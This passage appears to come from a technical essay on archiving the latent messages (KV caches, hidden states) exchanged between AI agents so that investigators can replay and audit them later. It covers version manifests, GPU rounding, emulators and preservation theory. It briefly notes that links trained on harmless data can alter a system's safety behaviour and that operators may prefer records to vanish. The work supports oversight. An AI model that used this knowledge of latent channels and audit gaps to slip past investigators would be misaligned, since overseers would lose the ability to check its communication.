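A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name. Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* mentions a researcher who found that a system behaved very differently after an update. The archive therefore needs the exact version that ran at the time.

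The archive also needs the weights in the number format that the operator deployed. Operators often quantize weights, rounding them from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. If the archive then keeps only the 16-bit original, it has a slightly different model from the one that ran, and checking the output text may not reveal this. In the comparison across number formats, the text diverged only where the top two tokens nearly tied, but the hidden states contained an error for every prompt, and the error grew from layer to layer. So two versions could write the same answer and still send different latent messages. Cankaya ranks number format above attention software and accelerator type as a source of numerical differences.

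It is safer to record the number format of every tensor, because a single label for the whole model may not be accurate enough. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, examined the published code for LayerCast, a method for making a model's outputs more repeatable. LayerCast's stated policy was to store weights as 16-bit numbers, but the code left the final output matrix in 32-bit form.

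If agents communicate through a link, the archive needs the link's weights too. Without them, the receiver gets vectors it can't use. Someone could train a replacement link, but it would be a poor basis for an audit. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that links trained only on harmless data can change a system's safety behaviour while the agents themselves stay frozen. An investigator using a replacement link might blame an agent for behaviour the original link caused, or miss that behaviour.

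LatentMAS has no trained link, but it has the correction matrix *W*<sub>a</sub>. An archive could recalculate it, as Zou and colleagues do for each run, but a different numerical library might produce a slightly different matrix, which would introduce a small error into every latent step. Storing the matrix takes 2 MB for hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 134 MB for 8,192, far less than the weights need.

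### Prompts, templates and tokenizers

A receiver's behaviour depends on its own prompt as well as on the message. If the critic's instructions are missing from the archive, a researcher can load the planner's cache into the critic and still not reproduce what the critic did. The prompt here includes documents the agent retrieved and results its tools returned, which may no longer be available from their original sources.

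Before a prompt reaches the model, a chat template wraps it in markers that show who is speaking, and often adds a standard introduction. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 also inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, runs meant to be identical received different prompts. This caused up to 37.60% divergence between accelerators on prompts that would otherwise have shown none. The divergence looked like a hardware effect, and the researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else. The templates for the other two models in those tests contain no date.

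An investigator who used that template in 2036 would give the model a date ten years too late. Every later position, including every latent step, could then differ from the original. Logging the template's version wouldn't help, because the template hasn't changed. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict replay mode that catches this, since any component that reads the clock fails the replay.

The simplest protection is to store the final token IDs, after the template has added its text. The archive still needs the original tokenizer, because without it nobody can turn the IDs back into words. A different version of the tokenizer may split the same sentence into different tokens, which shifts every position after the first difference. Investigators also need the tokenizer and the template to test what caused a decision by changing the prompt.

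### Position offsets and tensor layout

Many models rotate each key to mark its position, so a key in their stored caches has that position built into it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that when a system joins two caches, the sender's cache and the receiver's system prompt both start at position 1, and the software has to re-encode the positions to make one continuous sequence. If 300 positions now come before a key that used to be first, the software must rotate that key by the angle for 300 more positions.

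The archive should record the token positions and whether the software had already adjusted the keys for them when it saved the state. Otherwise, someone replaying the message may make the adjustment twice or not at all. The software would probably report no error, but the receiving model would treat parts of the message as nearer or further away than they were.

The record also has to describe how the cache is laid out. The cache is archived as one long row of numbers, which might contain all the keys and then all the values, or alternate between them at each layer. Within a layer, the numbers might run head by head or position by position. All these arrangements give a file of the same size, so a reader who assumes the wrong one may not notice. If the system sent only some of the layers, the record must specify which ones.

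Particle physicists have written rules for a very similar problem. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) asks experiments that publish a trained model to give the exact order of its inputs, their units, and any normalization or padding. It also asks for a file of sample inputs with the model's outputs. For a latent message, the equivalent of that file is a few values from the cache with their locations (for example, the first number of the key at layer 40, head 3, position 100), plus a short prompt with the hidden states it produced.

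### The conditions of the original run

With the right weights and inputs, a model can still produce slightly different hidden states. Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested which conditions have to match for a bit-exact result on NVIDIA hardware. The paper, from June 2026, lists five things to record:

1. The accelerator model, such as an A100 or an H100.
2. The exact weights, in the deployed number format.
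3. The parallel layout, meaning how the operator divided the model among several accelerators. Prefill and decode can have different layouts, which need separate entries.
4. The software versions, including NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, the PyTorch library, the attention and quantization software, and any custom code.
5. The batch size at each pass through the model, which is how many requests it processed together.

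Cankaya's repeated runs matched in every bit when these conditions were the same, except for a few quantized models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Changing one setting fixed this for one of those models.

Some of these differences are large. The hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B changed by 1% to 5% between CUDA 11.8 and CUDA 12.1, but didn't change between versions 12.8 and 12.9. The effect of even a small version change therefore can't be judged from the version numbers without testing. Placing whole layers on different accelerators also left the results unchanged, but the number of accelerators that share the work within a layer is one of the conditions that have to match.

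Batch size matters because it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect in any of Cankaya's experiments, so an archive can record how many there were without keeping other customers' data. For 80 latent steps, this means 80 small integers. If the operator mixes prefill and decode in a single pass, the archive must also record which stage each request was in and how long it was. Batch size is the item operators are most likely to lose, because it changes from moment to moment and can't be recovered if nobody logged it. Hardware and software versions stay the same for weeks, and someone can often look them up afterwards.

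The five conditions leave out sampling settings, such as the random seed and the temperature (how much randomness is allowed in choosing each token). Latent steps involve no sampling, so these settings don't affect them, but they do affect a sender that writes a plan, as in Interlat, and whichever agent writes the final answer. Without the settings, a reader of the archive can reproduce the token probabilities but not necessarily the same tokens, although keeping a list of the chosen tokens mostly solves this problem.

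Version numbers may not fully specify the computation either. Some software tries several forms of the same routine on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three types of accelerator, and it picked the same form for only three of nine typical matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on a single machine, its choice changed for one of the nine sizes. An archive should save the result of any such search along with the software.

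### Tools for reading the states

A verbalizer or probe works on states from one model, and usually from particular layers. If the tool is lost, archivists can still replay the message, but they can't describe its contents until someone trains a new tool. Each tool is also a trained model, so the archive needs most of the items above for it too, along with a record of which layer it reads and its error rate on states with known content.

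Better tools may well exist in ten years, and an archive can make them easier to build by storing texts with the hidden states they produced. At 8,192 two-byte numbers each, 10,000 such states take up about 164 MB. These pairs of texts and states would be especially valuable if the archive lost the model's weights.

### What physicists failed to keep

ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has years of experience preserving trained models so that outsiders can rerun its analyses. In the talk *ML preservation*, Procter (2025) counted more than ten sets of weights published by ATLAS, more than by any other experiment at the collider. But HEPData, a public database for particle physics, listed 32 analyses involving boosted decision trees, which are models that combine many small yes-or-no trees. Only seven of these included the weights. Another seven analyses were tagged with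 a neural-network format that ATLAS physicists use, but none had published the files. For at least one paper, the weights were lost within a couple of years of publication.

Storage costs can hardly explain this, since these models are tiny compared with a language model. Procter's explanation is that teams tend to publish when they really care about reuse, and that things go missing when one important person leaves. Companies that run AI agents have less reason than physicists to care about reuse, and some reason to prefer that a record disappears.

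Published weights weren't always enough to let outsiders reuse a model. Araz and colleagues describe one ATLAS search that released its weights and code but didn't describe the inputs and outputs or explain how to use the code. A second search published a neural network that takes one of its inputs from another trained model, which outsiders didn't have. When developers of five analysis tools rebuilt the second search, the network's scores differed significantly from those ATLAS had published and depended heavily on how the developers imitated the missing input. Some of the disagreement arose before the network was applied, so the missing model wasn't the only problem. Still, an investigator would face much the same difficulty with a latent message that had passed through a model that was later lost.

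Model files can also omit things that seemed too obvious to write down. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (Buckley, Corpe and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that converts old models into more durable formats. One ATLAS format leaves out the final function that turns a score into a probability, because the program calling the model decides whether to apply it. In one published model, no decision tree used the last input, so the file didn't show that this input existed. Newer formats have had problems too. For a time, the latest version of ONNX, the most common exchange format for trained models, produced files by default that the latest version of its own runtime couldn't load.

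### Checking the file and its environment separately

A stored model can stay identical bit for bit while the software around it changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small preservation tool that checks for changes in both the model and the software. When someone saves a model, the tool writes a manifest, a short file listing the model's hash, the Python version, the platform and the versions of relevant packages. Before anyone loads the model again, the tool checks the model file against the hash and the current software against the rest of the manifest. By default, it blocks loading if the file has changed but only warns if the software has.

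In 14 tests, Dhekne's Modelstamp reported every relevant package change and ignored the irrelevant ones. Checking a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds. At that rate, 140 GB of weights would take about seven minutes.

Modelstamp tracks nine packages, but a language model would need a much longer list. PyTorch isn't among the nine, and Dhekne acknowledges that Modelstamp doesn't fully record CUDA versions or accelerator drivers. After an upgrade from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, Modelstamp could report that the file and the environment both matched, even though the hidden states had moved by several percent. But a new package version may make no difference to the model. To find out whether a change matters, archivists have to run the stored test prompt and compare the hidden states.

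### A sample manifest

The manifest below is for a hypothetical handover from a planner to a critic, both running the same 70-billion-parameter model. Large items would be stored in separate files, each with its own hash.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Preservation objective | The critic makes the same choice, with token probabilities within 0.01 of the original |
| Message | 6,210 token positions and 80 latent steps; full KV cache of 2,061,107,200 bytes |
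| Means of recomputing it | All token IDs; the input vector for each latent step, saved after correction |
| Layout | Layer, key or value, head, position, number: 80 × 2 × 8 × 6,290 × 128 |
| Number format of the cache | bfloat16, lower byte first |
| Positions | 1 to 6,290; keys already rotated; critic's prompt starts at 6,291 |
| Weights | Complete files for the deployed version, with the number format of every tensor |
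| Links | No trained link; correction matrix *W*<sub>a</sub> attached |
| Tokenizer and template | Complete files; date in the template: 2 December 2026 |
| Prompts | Planner's and critic's instructions, the question, all tool results |
| Sampling | None for latent steps; temperature 0.6 and random seed for the final answer |
| Software | vLLM 0.11.2, PyTorch 2.9, CUDA 12.8, driver version; copies of all packages and custom code; saved results of any speed search |
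| Hardware and layout | Four H100 accelerators sharing each layer, for both prefill and decode |
| Batch sizes | One integer per pass, with the stage and length of each request if stages were mixed |
| Reading tools | Probes for layer 40, their weights and software, and their measured error rates |
| Known results | 20 sample values from the cache; a test prompt with its hidden states; the critic's original token probabilities |

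Apart from the weights and the cache, almost everything that has to be kept is small. Most of it is already on the operator's machines at the handover, so software could fill in the manifest automatically. Reconstructing the manifest from memory after an accident would be much harder.

### Where the chain can stop

The manifest lists software that depends on other software, which needs drivers and a particular chip. An archive can't preserve all of this forever, and under OAIS it doesn't have to, because the chain of dependencies may end at something the archive's users already understand. For a latent message, the best place to end the chain depends on why the message is being preserved.

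If the receiver only has to make the same choice again, the chain can stop at a written description of the model's arithmetic, along with the weights as plain lists of numbers in a documented format. A competent engineer could then write a new program to run the model. Buckley and colleagues similarly convert small decision-tree models into ordinary C++ or Python code that needs no other packages, and they expect it to behave identically "in perpetuity". Their approach becomes impractical for large models. One ATLAS search used 125,000 trees, which would need more than 30 million lines of code. A transformer should be easier, since nearly all of its bulk is in the weights and the instructions for using them are short. But the new program would add numbers in a different order from the original software, so its results would differ slightly.

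Reproducing a result bit for bit takes much more work, because it requires a description of how the original chip rounded its numbers. Cankaya wrote a program in C and Python that imitates several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It includes a 4 GB table of the results that one chip instruction gives for every possible input. If such a program covers the archived model and its software, a future reader needs a working C compiler and Python instead of the original chip, and both are far more common than any one accelerator.

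Either way, the engineer has to check the result. Araz and colleagues ask whether a model file saved in 2023 will still produce identical results in 2050, and they want archives to rerun their models periodically and convert the files when necessary. The stored test prompt makes such checks practical. If a rebuilt model's hidden states are 3% off, the engineer can compare them with the stored ones layer by layer to see where the difference begins.

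## Running the old model on later machines

By 2036 the accelerators that ran a 2026 agent may be scrap, and their drivers may not install on any computer still in use. An archive can keep the record unchanged and make a newer computer imitate the old one (emulation), or it can convert the record into a form that newer systems accept (migration). Archivists have debated this choice since the 1990s, mostly for word-processor files and databases, and much of the debate also applies to latent messages.

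### The argument for emulation

Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, brought emulation to archivists' attention with a magazine article in 1995. Rothenberg (1999), in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, set out the full argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Preserving a document means keeping its meaning, so later readers must be able to recreate how it originally looked and behaved.
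2. Nobody can write down everything a digital document does. The only adequate description is what happens when its own software opens it.
3. Nobody can fully describe the software either: "The only way to tell what a program really does is to run it." An archive should therefore keep the original program and operating system and run them unchanged.
4. Engineers can't build a computer without an exact specification. An archive can save that specification, and a later programmer can write an emulator from it.
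5. One emulator serves every program that ran on the machine, which spreads the cost over a great many documents.
6. Future computers only have to be able to compute anything computable, and preferably do it faster or more cheaply.

Rothenberg thought migration was much worse than emulation. Each new format requires a new conversion, nobody can predict when the next one will be due, and any damage carries over into later conversions. An archive can't put off the work, because the software that reads the old format may disappear in the meantime. With emulation, the archive can wait until someone wants the document. It could also test its emulators in advance and store the test programs, so that later programmers could use them to check their own emulators.

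The premises about behaviour suit latent messages better than they suit the documents Rothenberg had in mind. A reader can describe most of a letter's content without its word processor, but nobody can yet fully describe a KV cache's content without running the model that receives it. The premise about hardware is weaker. NVIDIA must have exact specifications for its accelerators, but it doesn't publish all the details that determine how they round numbers, so an archive can't save a complete specification.

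### Bearman's reply: keep the records, not the system

Three months later, Bearman (1999), in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records*, objected that Rothenberg was trying to preserve the wrong thing. Bearman's example is an employer's personnel database. Its records are the transactions that went in, such as a promotion, and the ones that came out, such as a payslip. If an archive captured the whole database at 12:15:32 today and emulated it perfectly in fifty years, it could produce payslips like those the system might have issued, but it wouldn't have any that the system did issue. Bearman wanted archives to capture the actual inputs and outputs at the time, along with their context, so that the old system would no longer need to run. The only exception was records that are themselves executable code.

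A latent message is a transaction in this sense, since one agent sent it and another received it. A stored cache records what the planner sent, whereas a cache produced by an emulated planner in 2036 shows only what it could have sent. This is another reason to keep the complete tensors after an accident. But Bearman's remedy assumes that people can read the inputs and outputs without the system, as they can read a payslip. People can't read a cache that way, so an archive of latent messages needs both the captured transaction and a working model.

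Bearman's practical objection was that companies own the software and specifications emulation depends on. Bearman called this an "absolute barrier" to emulating a system decades after it became obsolete. Rothenberg had covered the problem in a short section on "ancillary issues". Bearman also pointed out that Rothenberg cited no case study of migrating documents, and that if every translation loses information, emulation should lose it too, because it involves a more complicated translation.

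### Lorie's universal virtual computer

Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a middle way, the universal virtual computer, which is a very simple computer that exists only as a written design. Archivists write programs for it now, such as one that decodes an image format or imitates a real machine. Future programmers only have to implement the computer to run all the archived programs. Rothenberg mentioned a similar option, an emulator written for an abstract machine that would be easy to build later.

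Rosenthal, in the 2015 review *Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies*, considers the universal virtual computer a costly distraction. Only archivists had any use for it, so the project couldn't draw on the emulators that hardware companies and game enthusiasts were already writing. Rosenthal had more hope for WebAssembly, a common format for running programs in web browsers, because it might become a virtual machine that everyone supports for reasons other than preservation.

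Lorie's idea suits language models well. A transformer needs only a short program to run, which an archive could write in C or compile to WebAssembly. This avoids the problem Rosenthal describes, because millions of people depend on both languages for purposes other than digital preservation.

### What emulation had achieved by 2015

Most archives had chosen migration because setting up an emulator took more skill than their readers had. This was changing by the time of Rosenthal's review. The Internet Archive held nearly 36,000 software items, the oldest a space game from 1962, and visitors could run most of them in an ordinary browser. When the arts organisation Rhizome put three CD-ROM games from the 1990s online, visitors started 4,644 sessions in about two months. The computing for an average 15-minute visit to a similar work cost about two euro cents.

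Most of the effort went into preparation. Rosenthal reports that a curator needed 2 to 20 hours to set up an old operating system and another hour or two for a commercial program. Research software could take a few weeks of work. The runtime of a multi-agent system looks more like research software than a commercial program, because it has custom code and depends on exact software versions. An operator could avoid much of this work by saving the complete software environment while it still runs.

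Emulators also need maintenance. Two projects had trouble running Windows 95 and 98 on current versions of QEMU, a widely used free emulator, although older versions had apparently managed it. QEMU's developers work mainly for commercial users, who no longer care about Windows 95. An archive that stores an emulator for ten years without updating it may find that the emulator has become obsolete too.

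Rosenthal's legal findings support Bearman. In the United States, an archive generally needs permission from the owner of every component it copies and runs, sometimes including the fonts. Stanford had a collection of 12,000 to 15,000 software items from 934 publishers, and for many of them its staff couldn't find anyone to ask. The runtime of a language model has fewer owners, and large parts of it, such as PyTorch and vLLM, are open source. But NVIDIA owns the drivers and the main numerical libraries, so running an old model depends heavily on one company's consent.

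Rosenthal considered it "infeasible" to emulate a recent GPU, the type of graphics processor now used as an AI accelerator. Emulation would take far too much work, and manufacturers keep the necessary information as trade secrets. Scientific simulations that ran on GPUs would therefore remain "unpreservable", in Rosenthal's view. Rosenthal knew the subject firsthand, having joined NVIDIA's three founders when they started the company in 1993.

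### Freezing a program while it runs

A KV cache is a snapshot of an unfinished computation. Archivists have tried to preserve snapshots of other software too, so that a scholar can cite a particular moment in a game or simulation and a reader can resume from there. *Long-Term Preservation of a Software Execution State* (Gieschke, Rechert and Cochrane, 2023) compares two ways of preserving such snapshots.

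A virtual-machine snapshot saves the state of a whole emulated computer, including its devices. Restoring it requires the same virtual hardware and usually the same emulator. Rosenthal describes a system at Carnegie Mellon that couldn't use its saved memory if the version of QEMU had changed, and then had to start the old machine from scratch. A process snapshot saves the memory and processor registers of one running program and leaves the devices to the operating system. Gieschke and colleagues chose process snapshots because they depend less on the hardware.

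Snapshots still depended on the hardware in unexpected ways. Many programs check which features the processor has at startup and don't check again. A snapshot taken on a processor with certain instructions will naturally crash on a processor without them. But a snapshot from a processor that lacked these instructions also crashed on one that had them, even though the second processor could do everything the first could. The second processor needed more memory to save its registers than the program had set aside, so saving them overwrote whatever came next in memory.

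Gieschke and colleagues solved this by altering the programs so that they detect the same modest set of features on every machine. They expect future readers to restore the snapshots inside an emulator of a present-day computer. An old Macintosh program would then run in an emulator that runs inside a newer emulator. Yale University Library already uses process snapshots to open two archived websites, whose software otherwise takes minutes to load.

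A latent message is easier to preserve than a program. It contains no instructions or memory addresses, so any program that knows the layout of the arrays can load it. But errors are harder to notice, since a slightly wrong cache is unlikely to cause a crash. An operator could instead snapshot the whole inference program, which would capture settings that nobody thought to log. The snapshot would also depend on one type of accelerator and one driver, the dependencies an archivist most wants to avoid.

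### Why the order of addition changes the result

Even with the right weights, software and cache, a later machine may not compute the same numbers. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits for each number and round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in float16, whose largest number is 65,504. Adding from left to right gives

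(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Adding the last two numbers first gives

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The exact value of −65,504 + 1 is −65,503, but float16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65,504.

Every number in a hidden state comes from sums with thousands of terms. An accelerator splits each sum into groups, adds up the groups in parallel, and combines the results. The grouping depends partly on the kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library has many kernels for matrix multiplication and selects one based on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the library version. This explains the 1% to 5% change in hidden states between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1. Cankaya traces it to a cuBLAS release that changed the set of kernels, after which an A100 used different ones for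 the same work.

Batch size has a similar effect, because processing more requests together makes the matrices larger and can make the library use a different kernel. In Cankaya's prefill tests, the effect disappeared for sequences of more than about 4,000 tokens. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the sequence grew.

Engineers can also write batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result however many other requests share its batch. According to Cankaya, an early set from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims that the kernels for its V4 models add minimal overhead. An archive wouldn't need to record batch sizes for a system that used batch-invariant kernels.

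The accelerator's design also affects the results. Most of the arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add several products at once. An A100 adds eight float16 products to the running total at a time, and the older V100 adds four. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that these circuits don't follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. Rounding by the standard after every addition would need extra circuitry, and AI workloads usually tolerate the errors. In one small example from Badash and colleagues, a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002 comes out as 0 on an L40S and as 0.0020 on an A100.

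Cankaya compared the hidden states of one model on seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the A100 produced bit-identical states, as did two versions of the H100 and the later H200. All other pairs differed. An archive therefore doesn't need the original card, and a newer product with the same tensor cores may do just as well. But sharing a generation name doesn't guarantee a match. NVIDIA sells both the A40 and the A100 as Ampere, and their results differed by about as much as those of an A100 and an H100.

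### How far the text can drift

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how these small differences affect a model's answers. They ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in 12 configurations that varied the type of accelerator (L40S or A100), the number of accelerators (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The models always chose the most probable token, so with exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same text in all 12 configurations.

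In bfloat16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on 30 AIME competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, or almost three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On 500 easier mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. For two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME problems was under 2 points.

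In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs produced different words.

Computing in 32 bits takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method reduces both by storing the weights in 16 bits and widening them just before each multiplication. The extra precision makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove their cause. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions and found no size below which gaps stopped occurring. Near a tie, ten times more precision leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens, and only exact agreement prevents all changes.

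Feeding in the original tokens prevents this drift in text but not in latent steps. None of these experiments included latent steps, so the drift of a latent chain between real machines remains unmeasured.

### Imitating an accelerator on an ordinary processor

Rosenthal's conclusion about GPUs no longer holds for their arithmetic. Researchers with no access to trade secrets have fed chosen inputs to NVIDIA's tensor cores and worked out from the results how the cores add numbers.

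Badash and colleagues first determine the order in which the circuit adds products. They give a group of products very large values that cancel out and make all the other products tiny. If the circuit adds the group on its own, the large values cancel exactly and the tiny ones remain in the total, but if it mixes the group with the rest, some of the tiny values are lost and the total changes. Repeating this for every possible group among 16 products shows which additions happen inside which others. Further tests show how many bits the circuit keeps at each stage and how it rounds. Using these results, their program, Hawkeye, reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, with every bit correct in all tests. Hawkeye covers three generations of NVIDIA hardware, but it imitates only matrix multiplication, not a complete model.

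Khattak and Mikaitis modelled the tensor cores of eleven products, from the V100 of 2017 to the recent B200. They also begin with chosen inputs, but then compare the model with the real chip on about ten million random values. A person studies any mismatch, corrects the model, and runs the comparison again. They argue that earlier models were inaccurate because they relied on chosen inputs alone, which can reveal only the features that the test designers thought of. A sum of sixteen products of 8-bit numbers has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible inputs, so even random testing covers a minute fraction of them, and "bit-accurate" here means only that nobody has found a mismatch yet.

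Cankaya's emulator builds on these findings to imitate a whole language model, in roughly these steps:

1. For each small block of products, line them up with the largest one, drop the bits that fall outside a fixed window (26 bits on the A100), and add what remains as whole numbers.
2. Add the blocks in the order that the original kernel used. A catalogue lists which kernel cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape.
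3. Look up exponentials and similar functions in tables of the chip's own results, because its shortcuts for these functions differ slightly from the correct values.
4. Round to 16 bits wherever the accelerator would have written a result to memory.
5. Copy the compiler's shortcuts, such as merging a multiplication and an addition so that they round once instead of twice.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. In the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly when those accelerators used CUTLASS, an open NVIDIA kernel library. It also matched the A100 exactly in attention, across 71 million numbers, and in a complete pass through all 36 layers. Cankaya reports those last two tests only for the A100.

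Cankaya's program recalculates what NVIDIA's software would have produced, without running that software. Rothenberg wanted a different kind of emulation, which would run the original software unchanged on imitation hardware. Rothenberg rejected recalculation because nobody could specify what a word processor does. A transformer is much easier to specify, and programmers can compare every intermediate number with the original to find their mistakes. Recalculation also reduces the legal problem, because a replay no longer needs a copy of NVIDIA's drivers.

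### Limits of the emulator

The emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, so extending it to these models looks feasible, but nobody has demonstrated this. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA hardware. Other researchers have studied the matrix circuits of some AMD accelerators in the same way, and a second version could build on their work.

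For sequences shorter than about 250 tokens, cuBLAS on an H100 sometimes uses nvjet, a proprietary family of kernels that NVIDIA keeps secret. In a test with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the results of one multiplication differed from the emulator's. Cankaya treats these mismatches as an edge case because they disappear for longer sequences, but they could well be normal for latent steps. cuBLAS chooses kernels by matrix shape, and a model taking a latent step processes only one position per request, so its matrices are even smaller than those of a very short prompt. The published tests don't show whether the mismatches occur in latent steps, because they process whole sequences at once.

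Cankaya estimates the emulator's speed but doesn't measure it. The estimate assumes a large server processor that sustains about 16 trillion operations per second, and allows at least a tenfold slowdown for imitating the order of addition. Take a message of 6,290 positions from a 70-billion-weight model. Each position needs about two operations per weight:

2 × 70 billion × 6,290 ≈ 880 trillion operations

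The replay would take just under a minute at full speed, or about nine minutes with the slowdown. The real figure could be many times higher. An investigation might still accept a replay that took a day, but a service that wanted to check all its traffic this way could not accept that delay.

Timing is a more serious constraint for an archive. Someone has to build and test the emulator while there are still working accelerators with the original libraries installed, because the tables of exponentials and the catalogue of kernels both come from such a machine. After that, the emulator is an ordinary program with a fixed set of expected results, which archivists already know how to keep.

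### Fixing the order before the run

Cooper and colleagues avoid the need to imitate anything. Their system, ReproFuse, replaces the kernels for a model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of its arithmetic. The new kernels perform the same additions in the same order on every machine, and they follow four rules:

- Use only IEEE 754 arithmetic and never the tensor cores.
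- Don't search for the fastest settings on the local machine. Settings depend only on the shape of the matrices.
- Split long sums into fixed segments and combine the segments in a fixed order.
- In decode, give each request the same sequence of operations at any batch size up to 64.

Like LayerCast, ReproFuse stores weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. In seven test multiplications, its results were bit-for-bit identical on A100, L40S and H100 accelerators. LayerCast's results didn't match across all three in any of the seven.

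Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four sets of problems. With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text on at least two of the accelerators. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, one problem differed, where two tokens were exactly tied on the H100. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it does not use the tensor cores, which are the main reason to buy an H100. With ReproFuse, most layers ran faster on an L40S than on an H100.

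ReproFuse leaves attention, rotary position encoding, normalization and the choice of tokens to the existing software. This hardly matters for text, where only one token in 381,426 changed and the final answer stayed the same, but it matters a good deal for latent messages. Cooper and colleagues traced the changed token back to the first layer, where all three accelerators computed identical queries, keys and values, but the H100's attention then gave a slightly different result. That difference carries into every layer above, and so into the rest of the KV cache. When they compared the H100 with the other two accelerators, the gap between the top two token scores was identical at only 9.6% of positions.

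If someone extended the same rules to the remaining parts, an archive could replay a model exactly on any machine with standard arithmetic. The standard for that arithmetic, IEEE 754, dates from 1985 and anyone can obtain it, so the specification that Rothenberg's argument requires would exist. Rothenberg and Bearman had good reason to doubt that standards last, but a programmer can imitate this one in software even if no future chip follows it.

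However, the operator has to use such a system before anything goes wrong. ReproFuse can't help with a message that ordinary kernels produced, because the original machine may have added the numbers in a different order from the one ReproFuse fixes. The archive can build an emulator for runs that have already happened, provided that the operator recorded the conditions. Operators who care about speed will probably prefer emulation, since it adds almost no overhead for them and leaves the work to the archive.

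### How exact a replay has to be

An investigator can read a stored state without rerunning the old model, because a probe or verbalizer can work directly on the archived vector. If the archive kept only the token IDs, the investigator has to recompute the state. A difference of a few percent from the original will often be tolerable, although a change of accelerator can shift a probe's score. Such differences are often tolerable for training a new tool too, since training needs many pairs of texts and states but doesn't need each pair to be perfect.

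Repeating the receiver's decision is harder when the decision was close. Suppose an archive's maintainers guarantee that token probabilities can be reproduced to within 0.01. Cooper and colleagues found that with bfloat16 arithmetic, a change of accelerator typically moved the gap between the top two token scores by 0.063. If the receiver gave two tokens a probability of 50% each, that shift changes the probabilities by about 0.016, which is outside the guarantee. If it gave one of them 99%, the change is less than 0.001. An investigator with a different accelerator can therefore confirm a clear decision but may not be able to determine the outcome of a close one. Running the replay on several types of accelerator would at least show whether the decision was close.

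Regenerating a long chain of latent steps requires much closer agreement, because errors carry over from step to step. Suppose a new library version adds an error of 1% at every step. The formula from Zou, Xiong and Liu gives a possible error of about 9% in the 80th state if the steps neither amplify nor reduce existing errors. If each step multiplies them by 1.1, the error could be as large as the state itself after about 40 steps, and the second half of the chain might be unrelated to the original. Only an exact replay is safe unless the archive stored each step's input vector.

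If the archive stored only a hash of the message, an investigator who wants to prove a state is genuine by recomputing it must reproduce every bit, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. For the first few years, the easiest way is to rent the same type of accelerator and run the archived software on it. Cankaya got identical bits from A100s at two different cloud companies. Later, the investigator will need an emulator, or a model that ran with a fixed order of arithmetic throughout.

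Rounding the numbers before hashing them does not make the hashes of large messages match across machines. Where one machine computes 0.4999, another might compute 0.5001, and these round to 0 and 1. The full cache for 6,290 positions contains about a billion numbers, so a few are almost certain to fall on different sides of a rounding boundary.

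## Converting the record to newer formats and newer models

The alternative to emulation is migration. Swails (2009), in *Conceptions of Emulation, Migration, and Related Concepts in Digital Preservation Literature*, compared archivists' definitions and found broad agreement that migration means moving files out of obsolete formats. For example, an archivist would convert a WordStar document, which Word 2007 can't open, into a Word document. Thibodeau called this an "inherent paradox", because archivists promise to deliver a document unaltered but have to alter it to deliver it.

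Archivists get around the paradox by deciding in advance which features of a record a conversion must preserve. They call these its significant properties. For a letter, they might include the wording but not the font. Swails lists less obvious candidates, such as processing speed and hidden data, and stresses that people choose the properties. Lorie, who proposed the universal virtual computer, distinguished data files, whose content matters, from programs, whose behaviour matters. A latent message fits neither group well because it is stored as data, but much of what matters about it is how it changes the receiver's behaviour.

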